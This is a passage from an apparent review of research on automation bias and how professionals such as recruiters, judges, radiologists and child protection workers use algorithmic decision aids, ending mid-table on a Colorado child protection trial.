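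Recruiters who saw the 75 percent tool agreed with it in only 53 percent of cases. If they had ignored it and been right 72.3 percent of the time, like the group without AI, they would have agreed with it in about 61 percent of cases, assuming that they and the tool made their mistakes independently. They may have reacted against a tool that they knew to be mediocre. On the same assumptions, recruiters who ignored the 85 percent tool would have agreed with it about 66 percent of the time, so the observed 74 percent suggests a modest pull towards it. Dell'Acqua did not compute how often the group without AI would have agreed with each tool, which would have settled how much of the agreement was deference.

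Collins also suspects that people hardly react to the difference between 75 and 85 percent accuracy, and that the recruiters responded instead to the wording of their instructions. These described the better tool as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". If he is right, an agency could keep its better tool and describe it more modestly. He expects the time difference to replicate better than the accuracy difference, and the p-values support this.

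Recruiters with the 85 percent tool did slightly better than those with no AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, overstates the study's findings by reporting that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

Collins's remedy is harder to apply outside the experiment. In the experiment, the only aim was to predict a maths score, and software engineers had built the tools from the same survey that supplied the right answers. A child protection screener hears an allegation that the score may leave out, and a judge has to consider more than the chance of a new offence. Their overrides could be right far more often than the recruiters' were. Under the equation, though, their overrides still improve decisions only if more than half are right, assuming both kinds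 of error matter equally.

### Risk against other aims

Sentencing is a decision of this kind, because there is no single right answer to score a judge against. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 American judges to sentence fictional defendants. They varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and whether the judge received a risk assessment. This two-by-two design tests whether risk assessments affect the sentences of poorer and more affluent defendants differently.

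When judges were given a risk assessment, they became less likely to send relatively affluent defendants to jail or prison, but harsher towards relatively poor ones. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises the main result as more severe sentences for poor defendants but not for affluent ones. An average over all defendants could have hidden these effects, since a rise in severity for one group and a fall for the other may cancel out.

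One explanation is that judges found a risk assessment more convincing when it fitted what they already believed about poor people. Another is that the assessment changed how they interpreted poverty. A judge thinking about blame may treat a hard life as a reason for leniency, while a judge thinking about risk may see it as a sign that the defendant will offend again. Under this second explanation, judges read the facts just as carefully but use them differently.

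A risk score can change how likely a person thinks a bad outcome is, and also how much weight they give that likelihood against other aims, such as a defendant's liberty or a family's need for a loan. Green and Chen examined the second effect in a 2021 experiment in which lay participants played officials deciding on pretrial release or on government loans for home improvements. The scores made participants' predictions more accurate but also changed how they used those predictions. In the release cases, their decisions became more sensitive to increases in the risk they perceived. In the loan cases, they became more cautious.

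The distinction matters because better predictions don't make up for an unintended change in priorities. Suppose an official means to detain anyone with more than a 40 percent chance of failing to return to court. The official puts a defendant's chance at 30 percent, then raises the estimate to 35 after seeing the score. The official should still release the defendant. But if seeing a number makes the official give risk more weight, and so detain anyone above 33 percent, the defendant goes to jail. The new estimate may be more accurate, but the decision no longer follows the policy the official meant to apply.

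In earlier work from 2019, Green and Chen also found that scores raised lay participants' estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones. Skeem and colleagues found a similar pattern with poverty. However, the lay participants had no training in the law on pretrial release and had never had to defend a decision in court, so the change in priorities remains better established for them than for judges.

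### Advice that fits what people already think

People show selective adherence when they follow advice that fits their prior views and discount advice that doesn't, for example by accepting a score more readily when it matches a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands to distinguish this from automation bias. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

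Participants did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the expert. This is a narrow test of automation bias, because people who deferred heavily to both would produce the same result. It does suggest that people give a recommendation little extra weight when it comes from a computer.

In a second experiment Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again the source of the advice, algorithm or person, made no significant difference. The researchers did not find this selective adherence when they repeated the design with civil servants. They suggest that civil servants had become more wary after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm when investigating families claiming childcare benefits.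 The experiment doesn't establish whether the scandal, professional training or something else explains the difference.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers seemed to prefer advice that suited them, trusting and following recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to the officers' trust. The researchers conclude that officers who think for themselves can catch a faulty recommendation but can also dismiss a fair one that would have corrected their own bias.

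However, following congenial advice more often does not establish selective adherence. Suppose an officer choosing between two districts would pick the north 60 percent of the time without advice, and any recommendation raises the chance of picking the recommended district by ten percentage points. The officer then goes north 70 percent of the time when told to go north, and south 50 percent of the time when told to go south. The officer follows the congenial advice more often, although both recommendations had the same effect. To show that people discount unwelcome advice, a researcher needs a group that decides without advice, and has to find that unwelcome advice moved people less than congenial advice did.

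### Professionals and a discriminatory tool

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether people who supervise a discriminatory tool correct it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from human resources and half from banking.

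The applicants were drawn from 528 members of the public who had already added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed, so a recruiter earned about 17 cents for each sum that the applicant got right.

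The researchers randomly assigned each professional to one of three groups. The first had no AI. The second used a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and the third used a "generic" tool that took both into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. In the developers' checks, the generic tool was about 91 percent accurate, compared with 84.5 percent for the fair tool, but the developers had no separate test data and warn that their checks may overstate the tools' accuracy. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic tool might lead them to discriminate.

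Despite the warning, professionals were as likely to follow the generic tool as the fair one. They followed neither very closely. Even when a tool put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Because they didn't, the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

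The tools' weak influence was still enough to change who got the job or the loan. The professionals favoured women when they worked without AI, showed no preference with the fair tool, and discriminated against women with the generic tool. A small influence can have this effect because it pushes every choice in the same direction. If a tool raises the man's chance of being chosen by five percentage points in each of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, about 50 jobs that would have gone to women go to men. An agency that saw its staff reject nearly half of a tool's recommendations might wrongly conclude that they were correcting it.

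The professionals also favoured German applicants, and the fair tool did not remove that preference. Removing nationality from a model stops the model from adding to the bias, but professionals can still look at the applicant's nationality on the same screen.

The experiment found little sign of selective adherence in the strict sense. Before making any choices, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Those preferences influenced their choices to the same degree in all three groups, so neither tool increased the effect of people's biases. Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that professionals overrode the fair tool in favour of applicants they preferred, and followed the generic tool more often when its advice matched their preferences. Both findings can be true because, as with the police officer and the two districts, preferences and advice can each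 influence a choice without changing the other's effect.

EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim for people who, like the participants, stand to gain money from a tool that discriminates. Follow-up interviews and workshops with thirteen participants helped explain why. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a tool, and feedback on whether its recommendations had proved right.

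### What an invented case leaves out

Lay people and professionals did not always respond the same way in these studies. The changes in how people weigh risk come from lay participants. Selective adherence appeared in one of the teacher experiments but not among civil servants. The better supported findings among professionals are that recruiters spend longer when the tool is weaker, that HR and banking staff's decisions move towards a discriminatory tool's recommendations even though they often reject its advice, and that judges can respond to a risk assessment differently for poor and affluent defendants. Professionals did not simply follow the tool's recommendations in any of these studies. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did not follow even the almost perfect tool about 15 percent of the time.

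Most of the experiments measured decisions rather than attention, so a harsher sentence after a risk assessment doesn't show whether the judge skimmed the rest of the case. Dell'Acqua's experiment is an exception because it recorded clicks and timings.

Written cases also remove much of what a professional would otherwise attend to. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, describe a judge's prediction as

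Ŷ = g(X, U, ε)

Here X is the recorded data that an algorithm can also use; U is what only the judge can see, such as signs of remorse; and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner when it has no bearing on risk. A short vignette contains plenty of X and very little U or ε. An experiment that uses one can therefore show whether a score changes how people handle the recorded facts, but not whether the score makes a judge pay less attention to the person in the courtroom or protects a tired judge from being swayed by an irrelevant impression.

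The score may also stand out more in a vignette than in a thick case file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. Their review is not systematic and mostly covers the United States, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that an effect will be as large in a courtroom as in an experiment.

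The stakes also differed from those in real casework. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could lose up to $20, and in the Joint Research Centre's experiment HR professionals earned about €6.00 on average from their choices and banking professionals about €4.40. Nobody would face an inquiry over a bad decision, so these experiments are poor evidence about fear of blame. Participants also had less reason to save effort than they would at work. A recruiter with an hour set aside for 44 applications has no other cases waiting and can't use the time saved on one case to visit a family or return a call.

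Participants also saw a tool fail more often than many professionals would. Over 32 applications, the 75 percent accurate tool was wrong about eight times and the 85 percent accurate tool about five. A screener might handle hundreds of reports before a child in serious danger is given a low score. Complacency probably grows over long stretches without a visible mistake, and a one-hour experiment is too short to observe this.

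## Decision aids in medicine and aviation

Researchers in aviation and medicine can measure attention more directly than those who study courts or welfare offices. A simulator can record whether someone noticed a failing gauge, and an eye tracker can record which parts of an X-ray a radiologist looked at. A biopsy or a cancer registry often shows later whether the radiologist was right. Medical researchers have also studied decision aids in both small laboratory tests and screening programmes with hundreds of thousands of patients.

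### Missed events and wrong recommendations

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In an early experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task that required watching several gauges. Some students also had a computer aid, usually but not always right, that alerted them to events and recommended actions. All the students could see the gauges, which were always right.

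Students without the aid monitored better than students with it. Those with the aid made errors of omission, missing events that it failed to announce, and errors of commission, following recommendations that contradicted both the gauges and their training.

Errors of omission take far more work to prevent than errors of commission. If a screening tool flags 5 of 100 cases, an official can catch the false alarms by reading five files closely. To catch the serious cases the tool missed, the official has to read the other 95, almost all of which will turn out to be harmless.

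### Rare targets

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, describe an experiment on this low-prevalence effect by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). Participants found about 93 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, and about 70 percent when 1 percent did.

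Most of the basic research on this effect used people with no medical training, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe also found it in a clinic. They inserted test cases into radiologists' ordinary work, where fewer than 1 percent of cases are cancers. The radiologists missed substantially more of the test cancers in the clinic than in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancers.

This is probably because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. Stopping sooner is not necessarily careless, because if only one image in 200 contains a cancer, another ten seconds on any one of them will rarely find anything.

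Sorting cases by a screening score makes targets more common in one queue and rarer in another. Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer, and radiologists normally find 80 of the cancers. A score then puts 80 of these women in a small high-risk queue and 20 in a large low-risk one. If radiologists find 90 percent of the cancers in the high-risk queue and 60 percent in the low-risk queue, they find eight more in the first and four fewer in the second than they would at their usual rate. The total rises from 80 to 84, but a woman whose cancer received a low score is less likely to have it found than before.

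Radiologists seem to behave differently when cancers are common. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women with cancer. The hospital's own radiologists had read the same images in routine screening, where they recalled 61 percent of the women with cancer and cleared 98 percent of the healthy women. The study's radiologists recalled 81 percent of the women with cancer but cleared only 67 percent of the healthy women.

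The researchers think the study's radiologists, who had not been told how many of the images showed cancer, gradually realised that the share was high. That is plausible, but the radiologists were also different people from the original readers, had no earlier images for comparison, and knew that their decisions would not send any woman for further tests. Any of these differences could have made them more willing to flag an image.

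### Wrong advice and experience

Agencies could rely on senior staff to catch a tool's mistakes if experience protected people from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 images, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, weighted for 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

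| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70 percent of the time, and the less experienced radiologists did worse than that. They rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and misread most of the images that came with incorrect ones.

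The radiologists did not rate the images without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many they would have got right alone. Some of the 12 images might have been hard in any case. The error rate was also high for a tool that had just been right ten times in a row. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. The numbers are small, but they suggest that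 false alarms have much less effect on more experienced readers.

A professional who changes a rating after seeing AI output is not necessarily deferring to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for such changes. When they changed a rating, some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, about as many had trusted the AI over their own first judgement, and others gave a different or unclear reason. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the AI.

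Professionals may fail to spot a tool's bad reasoning even when they are shown an explanation of its answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians became somewhat more accurate with predictions from an ordinary model and less accurate with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Highlighting the areas of the X-ray behind the prediction did not reliably undo this loss of accuracy, even when those areas had nothing to do with the disease.

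A map that highlights part of an image shows a clinician where a model's prediction came from, but not why that area matters. The clinician still has to work out whether the area is relevant, which takes attention that the aid may have reduced. Breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane warns that such a map can make a wrong assessment more convincing (Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*).

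### Combining a prediction with one's own reading

Professionals can also misuse a decision aid by combining it poorly with their own judgment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own readings, and treated the two as independent evidence even though both came from the same image. Participants in the later fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and others also gave the AI too little weight.

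Treating an AI's warning as independent evidence when it reflects the same sign a radiologist has already seen overstates the probability of disease. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31 percent. The AI also flags the image as suspicious, and its warning alone would be equally informative. If the AI has detected an independent sign of disease, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64 percent. If it has only reacted to the same shadow, the probability should stay at about 31 percent.

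A radiologist who assumes the AI's judgment is independent of their own will therefore be too confident whenever the AI agrees with them for the same reason. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI than to a person with AI support. A child protection worker can make the same mistake after reading a family's history, becoming worried, and then seeing a high score computed from that history. The score may reflect only the length of the history.

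### Where radiologists look

Eye tracking can help explain how errors happen. In early work that Brunyé and colleagues describe, Kundel and Nodine sorted the lung nodules that radiologists missed by whether and how long they had looked at them. About 30 percent were search errors, where the radiologist's eyes never landed on the nodule. In another 25 percent, the radiologist looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, which Kundel and Nodine took as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45 percent, the radiologist looked for longer but still didn't report it, which they counted as a wrong decision.

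This division matters for decision aids because a mark on an image mainly helps the radiologist find and recognise a lesion. The radiologist still has to decide what the lesion means. Three recent studies measured how decision aids affect the search.

| Study | Readers and images | Gaze with the aid | Reading time | Accuracy with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto and colleagues | 3 radiologists, chest X-rays with a correctly marked lesion | 1.3 seconds longer on the lesion, more of the lungs covered | 4.9 seconds longer | Right on 89% instead of 72% of marked lesions |
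| Gommers, Verboom and colleagues | 12 radiologists, 150 mammograms | 1.0 second longer on the lesion, less of the breast covered | No clear change | Better overall |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 readers, 60 mammograms, many with AI errors | Slightly fewer pauses on cancers the AI missed | Longer on images with more marks | Found 39% instead of 71% of cancers the AI missed |

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) compared how radiologists read mammograms with and without AI support. They looked at the area of the lesion for 5.4 seconds with the support and 4.4 seconds without it. Their gaze covered 9.5 percent of the breast with the support and 11.1 percent without it. Average reading time was about 30 seconds either way, so the tool changed where the radiologists looked more than how long they took.

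The radiologists' accuracy also improved. Given one mammogram with cancer and one without, the chance that a radiologist would rate the one with cancer as more suspicious rose from 93 to 97 percent. The researchers call this a more efficient search. That seems fair for a tool that mostly marks the right places, since a radiologist loses little by skipping healthy tissue. But radiologists would also have examined a smaller area if they had stopped looking for what the tool had missed, and an average over mostly correct marks cannot rule that out.

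Matsumoto and colleagues limited their gaze analysis to images where the box correctly marked a lesion. Their accuracy figures also include some images where the boxes were wrong, and the three radiologists' results on those images differed sharply. On 12 images, the system left a real lesion unmarked and drew no other box. One radiologist found 8 of these lesions without the system but only 2 with it. The other two found slightly more with the system (8 instead of 7, and 7 instead of 5).

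The radiologist who missed so many unmarked lesions was also misled by boxes in the wrong place, correctly clearing only 2 of 12 healthy images with a false box, compared with 7 of the same 12 without one. This radiologist typically took about 5 seconds to read an image with correct boxes, while the others took 13 to 15. The boxes do not seem to explain the speed, since the same radiologist took only about 4 seconds without them. A fast reader may have less independent evidence to weigh against the tool's output, though results from only three people can do no more than suggest this.

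In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the AI is wrong. They tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. For these 14, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it.

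False alarms did no such damage. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21 to 39 percent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did so with it, even though the software had drawn three marks. The marks' suspicion scores were low (35, 35 and 10 percent), which may have reassured the readers.

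So these experienced readers could dismiss a false alarm, as the most experienced readers of the brain scans had, but they did badly when the AI missed a cancer. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Paola Clauser, a breast imaging specialist, makes the same contrast in an editorial on the study. This may be because a mark prompts readers to look and judge, and an unmarked area doesn't. If so, an agency that tests its staff only with wrongly high scores will probably underestimate how much they rely on the tool.

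It is less clear that the readers missed cancers because they searched less. The measured change in gaze was small, although Pesapane writes that the gaze data explain the mechanism. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes) per second instead of 0.47. Over a 25-second reading, that is about 11 pauses instead of 12. The lost pause could matter if it would have landed on the cancer, but it seems a weak explanation for such a large fall in detection. If most misses come from errors of recognition and decision, as in Kundel and Nodine's work, some readers may have looked at the cancer without reporting it because the software had not marked it.

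The study set also contained many more AI errors than would occur in a clinic, and the readers had little experience with such tools. Daily users might learn where a tool tends to err, or they might trust it more.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues similarly found that their three radiologists' judgments moved towards the AI's when they reread the 758 mammograms with it. Reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds per examination. The radiologists recalled 75 percent of the women with cancer instead of 81 percent, and cleared 86 percent of the healthy women instead of 67 percent. They found 16 cancers they had missed without the AI, but missed 39 they had previously found.

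The radiologists were more likely to withdraw a suspicion based on a subtle sign, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than one based on calcium deposits, which are easier to point to. The AI therefore had most influence where the radiologist's own evidence was hard to put into words. Officials may likewise set aside an uneasy impression from a phone call when the score on the screen is low.

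### Mammography in routine use

Tools that perform well in a laboratory may not perform well in a clinic. Pesapane recounts that an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms came into wide use in the United States, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit. The case for the current tools therefore rests mainly on studies of real screening.

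The strongest of these is the randomised MASAI trial in Sweden. Its software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only examinations that scored 10 received the usual reading by two radiologists, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

If the single readers had become careless with low-scoring mammograms, we would expect more interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20 percent. It narrowly succeeded, as the results are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more.

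Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of the cancers found either at screening or between screenings, while standard screening caught 73.8 percent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), although the researchers present these counts only descriptively.

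The trial shows that the arrangement works as a whole, which is the main question for a screening programme. It cannot show how carefully a radiologist looked at an image with a score of 3. The radiologists may have looked less closely at low scores and made up for it elsewhere, as in the example of the two queues. The 2026 study of software versions gives some idea of how many cancers this could affect. The version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1 percent of cancers found at screening, but to only 45 percent of interval cancers. More than half of the cancers that surfaced later would therefore have gone to a single reader, though some may not have been visible at the time.

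Data on reading times come from PRAIM, an observational study of 12 German screening sites in which two radiologists read each woman's images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared about 261,000 women for whom at least one radiologist used AI support with about 201,000 for whom neither did. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases. Its "safety net" raised an alert if a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious.

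Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with no tag and 99 seconds on those in the safety net. That fits the prediction that people skim cases a score seems to settle. But the researchers could not measure how long radiologists took when working without AI, and clearly healthy images probably take less time anyway, so we don't know how much of the difference came from the tag.

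The researchers acknowledge that automation bias may make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women when the software tags an examination as normal. The same bias could also lead them to miss more cancers. The study's counts allow a rough check of this risk because the software rated every examination, including those that radiologists read without seeing its rating.

| Examinations rated normal by the software | AI group | Control group |
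|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent for discussion by several radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists in the AI group were as willing as those in the control group to send a normal-tagged examination for further discussion, but the AI group found fewer cancers among these examinations. The comparison involves only 45 cancers, and cases were not randomly assigned to radiologists, so the difference could come from chance or from who chose to use the software. In many of the AI group's examinations, only one of the two radiologists had seen the tag. The figures are consistent with some loss of attention to low-risk cases, but they don't establish it.

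Any such loss was small compared with the gain from the safety net, which raised 2,233 alerts after radiologists had cleared an examination. The radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other alerts, and only later follow-up can show how often they were right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without.

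Some radiologists also used the software in a way its designers had not expected. They worked through the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest, for practical reasons such as a missing zoom function and the difficulty of sharing notes between the two systems. As a result, they read many of the suspicious examinations without AI support. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this, and some of them worked for the vendor, so independent replication would be useful.

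### Detection after the tool is switched off

Regular use of a decision aid might also change how well professionals work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps during bowel examinations. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI before and after the centres introduced the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of these patients afterwards.

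The centres used the date of the examination to decide whether the doctor would have AI, which largely prevented doctors from keeping it for patients who seemed likely to have polyps and examining easier patients without it. But that assignment began only when the tool arrived, so it cannot remove differences between the earlier and later periods. If the later patients were younger, or the doctors busier, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill. For example, if doctors detect adenomas in 35 percent of older patients and 20 percent of younger ones, a drop in the share of older patients from two thirds to one third would lower the overall detection rate from 30 to 25 percent. Statistical adjustment can account for age, but not for changes that nobody recorded.

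A comparison with centres that did not adopt the tool would show whether detection was falling anyway. In a stronger design, researchers would randomly choose which centres get the tool first and test all of them without it at regular intervals.

Even if exposure to AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to a computer pointing out polyps might search less actively without it, while still being able to find them. A warning at the start of the examination could restore their performance, whereas lost skill would take practice to recover. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by telling a random half of the doctors that the study will check their detection rate that day.

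### What carries over to officials

The findings on experience should concern agencies with high staff turnover. In Los Angeles, many of the child protection workers who would use the score were new to the job, and inexperienced readers were the most easily swayed by wrong advice. Experienced staff may also need help with serious cases that receive low scores, since experience did not protect the British readers when the AI missed a cancer.

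The low-prevalence effect should carry over best to the lowest-scoring cases. A Colorado child with a score of 1 had less than a 0.5 percent chance of removal, and about 0.6 percent of the women in PRAIM had a cancer detected. Workers who know that low-scoring cases are almost never serious have the same reason to stop reading early as a radiologist reviewing images tagged normal.

Sorting cases by score works less well, however, when the score leaves many serious cases in the low-risk group. In the mammography example, 80 of 100 cancers were in the high-risk queue. The Los Angeles model flagged only about 41 of every 100 children who later went into care. If detection rose from 80 to 90 percent among the flagged children and fell from 80 to 60 percent among the others, staff would catch about 4 more serious cases in the first group and miss about 12 more in the second. The true loss could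 be smaller, because 8 percent of the unflagged children went into care, a much higher rate than that of cancer in screening. Still, MASAI's success doesn't show that sorting would work with a less accurate score.

The eye-tracking results apply less well to screening scores. A box on an X-ray shows the radiologist where to look, and checking it takes a second or two. A screener who sees a score of 17 cannot tell which record caused it and has to go through the whole file to check it. A screening score is therefore more like the overall ratings in Dratsch's experiment than the boxes in Matsumoto's, and the gains that radiologists made from looking longer at a marked area are a poor guide to the effects of a bare score.

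A mammogram also contains nearly all the evidence that the radiologist has to judge. If a cancer appears a year later, someone can reopen the image and see whether it was visible. An official often has to gather evidence by asking a caller another question or visiting a home. If a low score leads a screener to end a call early, the file will not contain what further questions would have revealed.

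Finally, medicine has a fairly independent way to check its decisions. Cancer registries record tumours even in women whom the radiologists cleared, so MASAI could count interval cancers in both groups. When a child protection agency closes a report, it may never learn what happened to the child unless someone reports the family again. Even the outcome that the Colorado tools predict, removal from home, is partly the agency's own decision. An agency that copied MASAI's division of labour could measure the time it saved within weeks, but it might be unable to count the children it had missed.

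## Randomised trials inside agencies

In a randomised trial inside an agency, the agency shows its staff the score for some real cases, chosen at random, and withholds it for the rest. Experiments with invented cases may not show how professionals use a score when a child or a defendant is at risk, because the decisions have no consequences for anyone. Trials inside agencies measure decisions and outcomes better than attention, because few of them record what staff read or discussed.

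Five trials address this question, three of them in child protection. Grimon and Mills ran one in a large Colorado county. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on another in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated the third in Douglas County, which introduced its tool in February 2019 as a year-long trial (Centre for Social Data Analytics, *Douglas County Decision Aid*). Outside child protection, Imai and colleagues (2023) tested a pretrial score with one judge. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of admissions scores at a selective American university. In all five trials, the professionals kept the final decision.

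| Trial | Who saw the score | When | What they decided | What varied at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of about five workers | After hearing the allegation | Whether to investigate | Whether the family's scores appeared |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors | Alongside the case records | Which cases needed closer scrutiny | Access to the score |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Teams of workers | After a first discussion | Whether to investigate | Which teams had the score |
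| Imai and colleagues | One judge | Before ruling | Pretrial release | Whether the judge received the score |
| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | Alongside the application | Whom to admit | Which of two scores appeared |

### Less harm from the same number of investigations

The Colorado trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. The first time a family came up, the software randomly assigned it to have its scores shown or hidden, and the family kept that status if someone reported it again. Teams opened the tool for every family, and when they found no score for a family in the control group, they noted that and continued the discussion. About 170 workers took part, and the same people handled both kinds of case. If they applied what they learned from the tool to families without a score, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

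Most child protection records reflect what the agency chose to do, so they are a poor measure of harm. Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state instead. They counted six kinds of visit that often accompany abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the family entered the trial so that medical care prompted by an investigation would not count as harm. They then averaged the six counts for each child, after converting each to a common scale:

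h = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅ + z₆) / 6

z = (child's count − control group's average) / control group's standard deviation

Dividing each count by its standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies between children, stops the most common kind of visit from dominating the average. The researchers then rescaled h so that the control group had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A child who scored above 0 on this harm index had more worrying visits than the control group's average.

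The harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the agency moved to foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the other children, so the effect is about a ninth of that gap. The table shows the effect by type of visit.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p |
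|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
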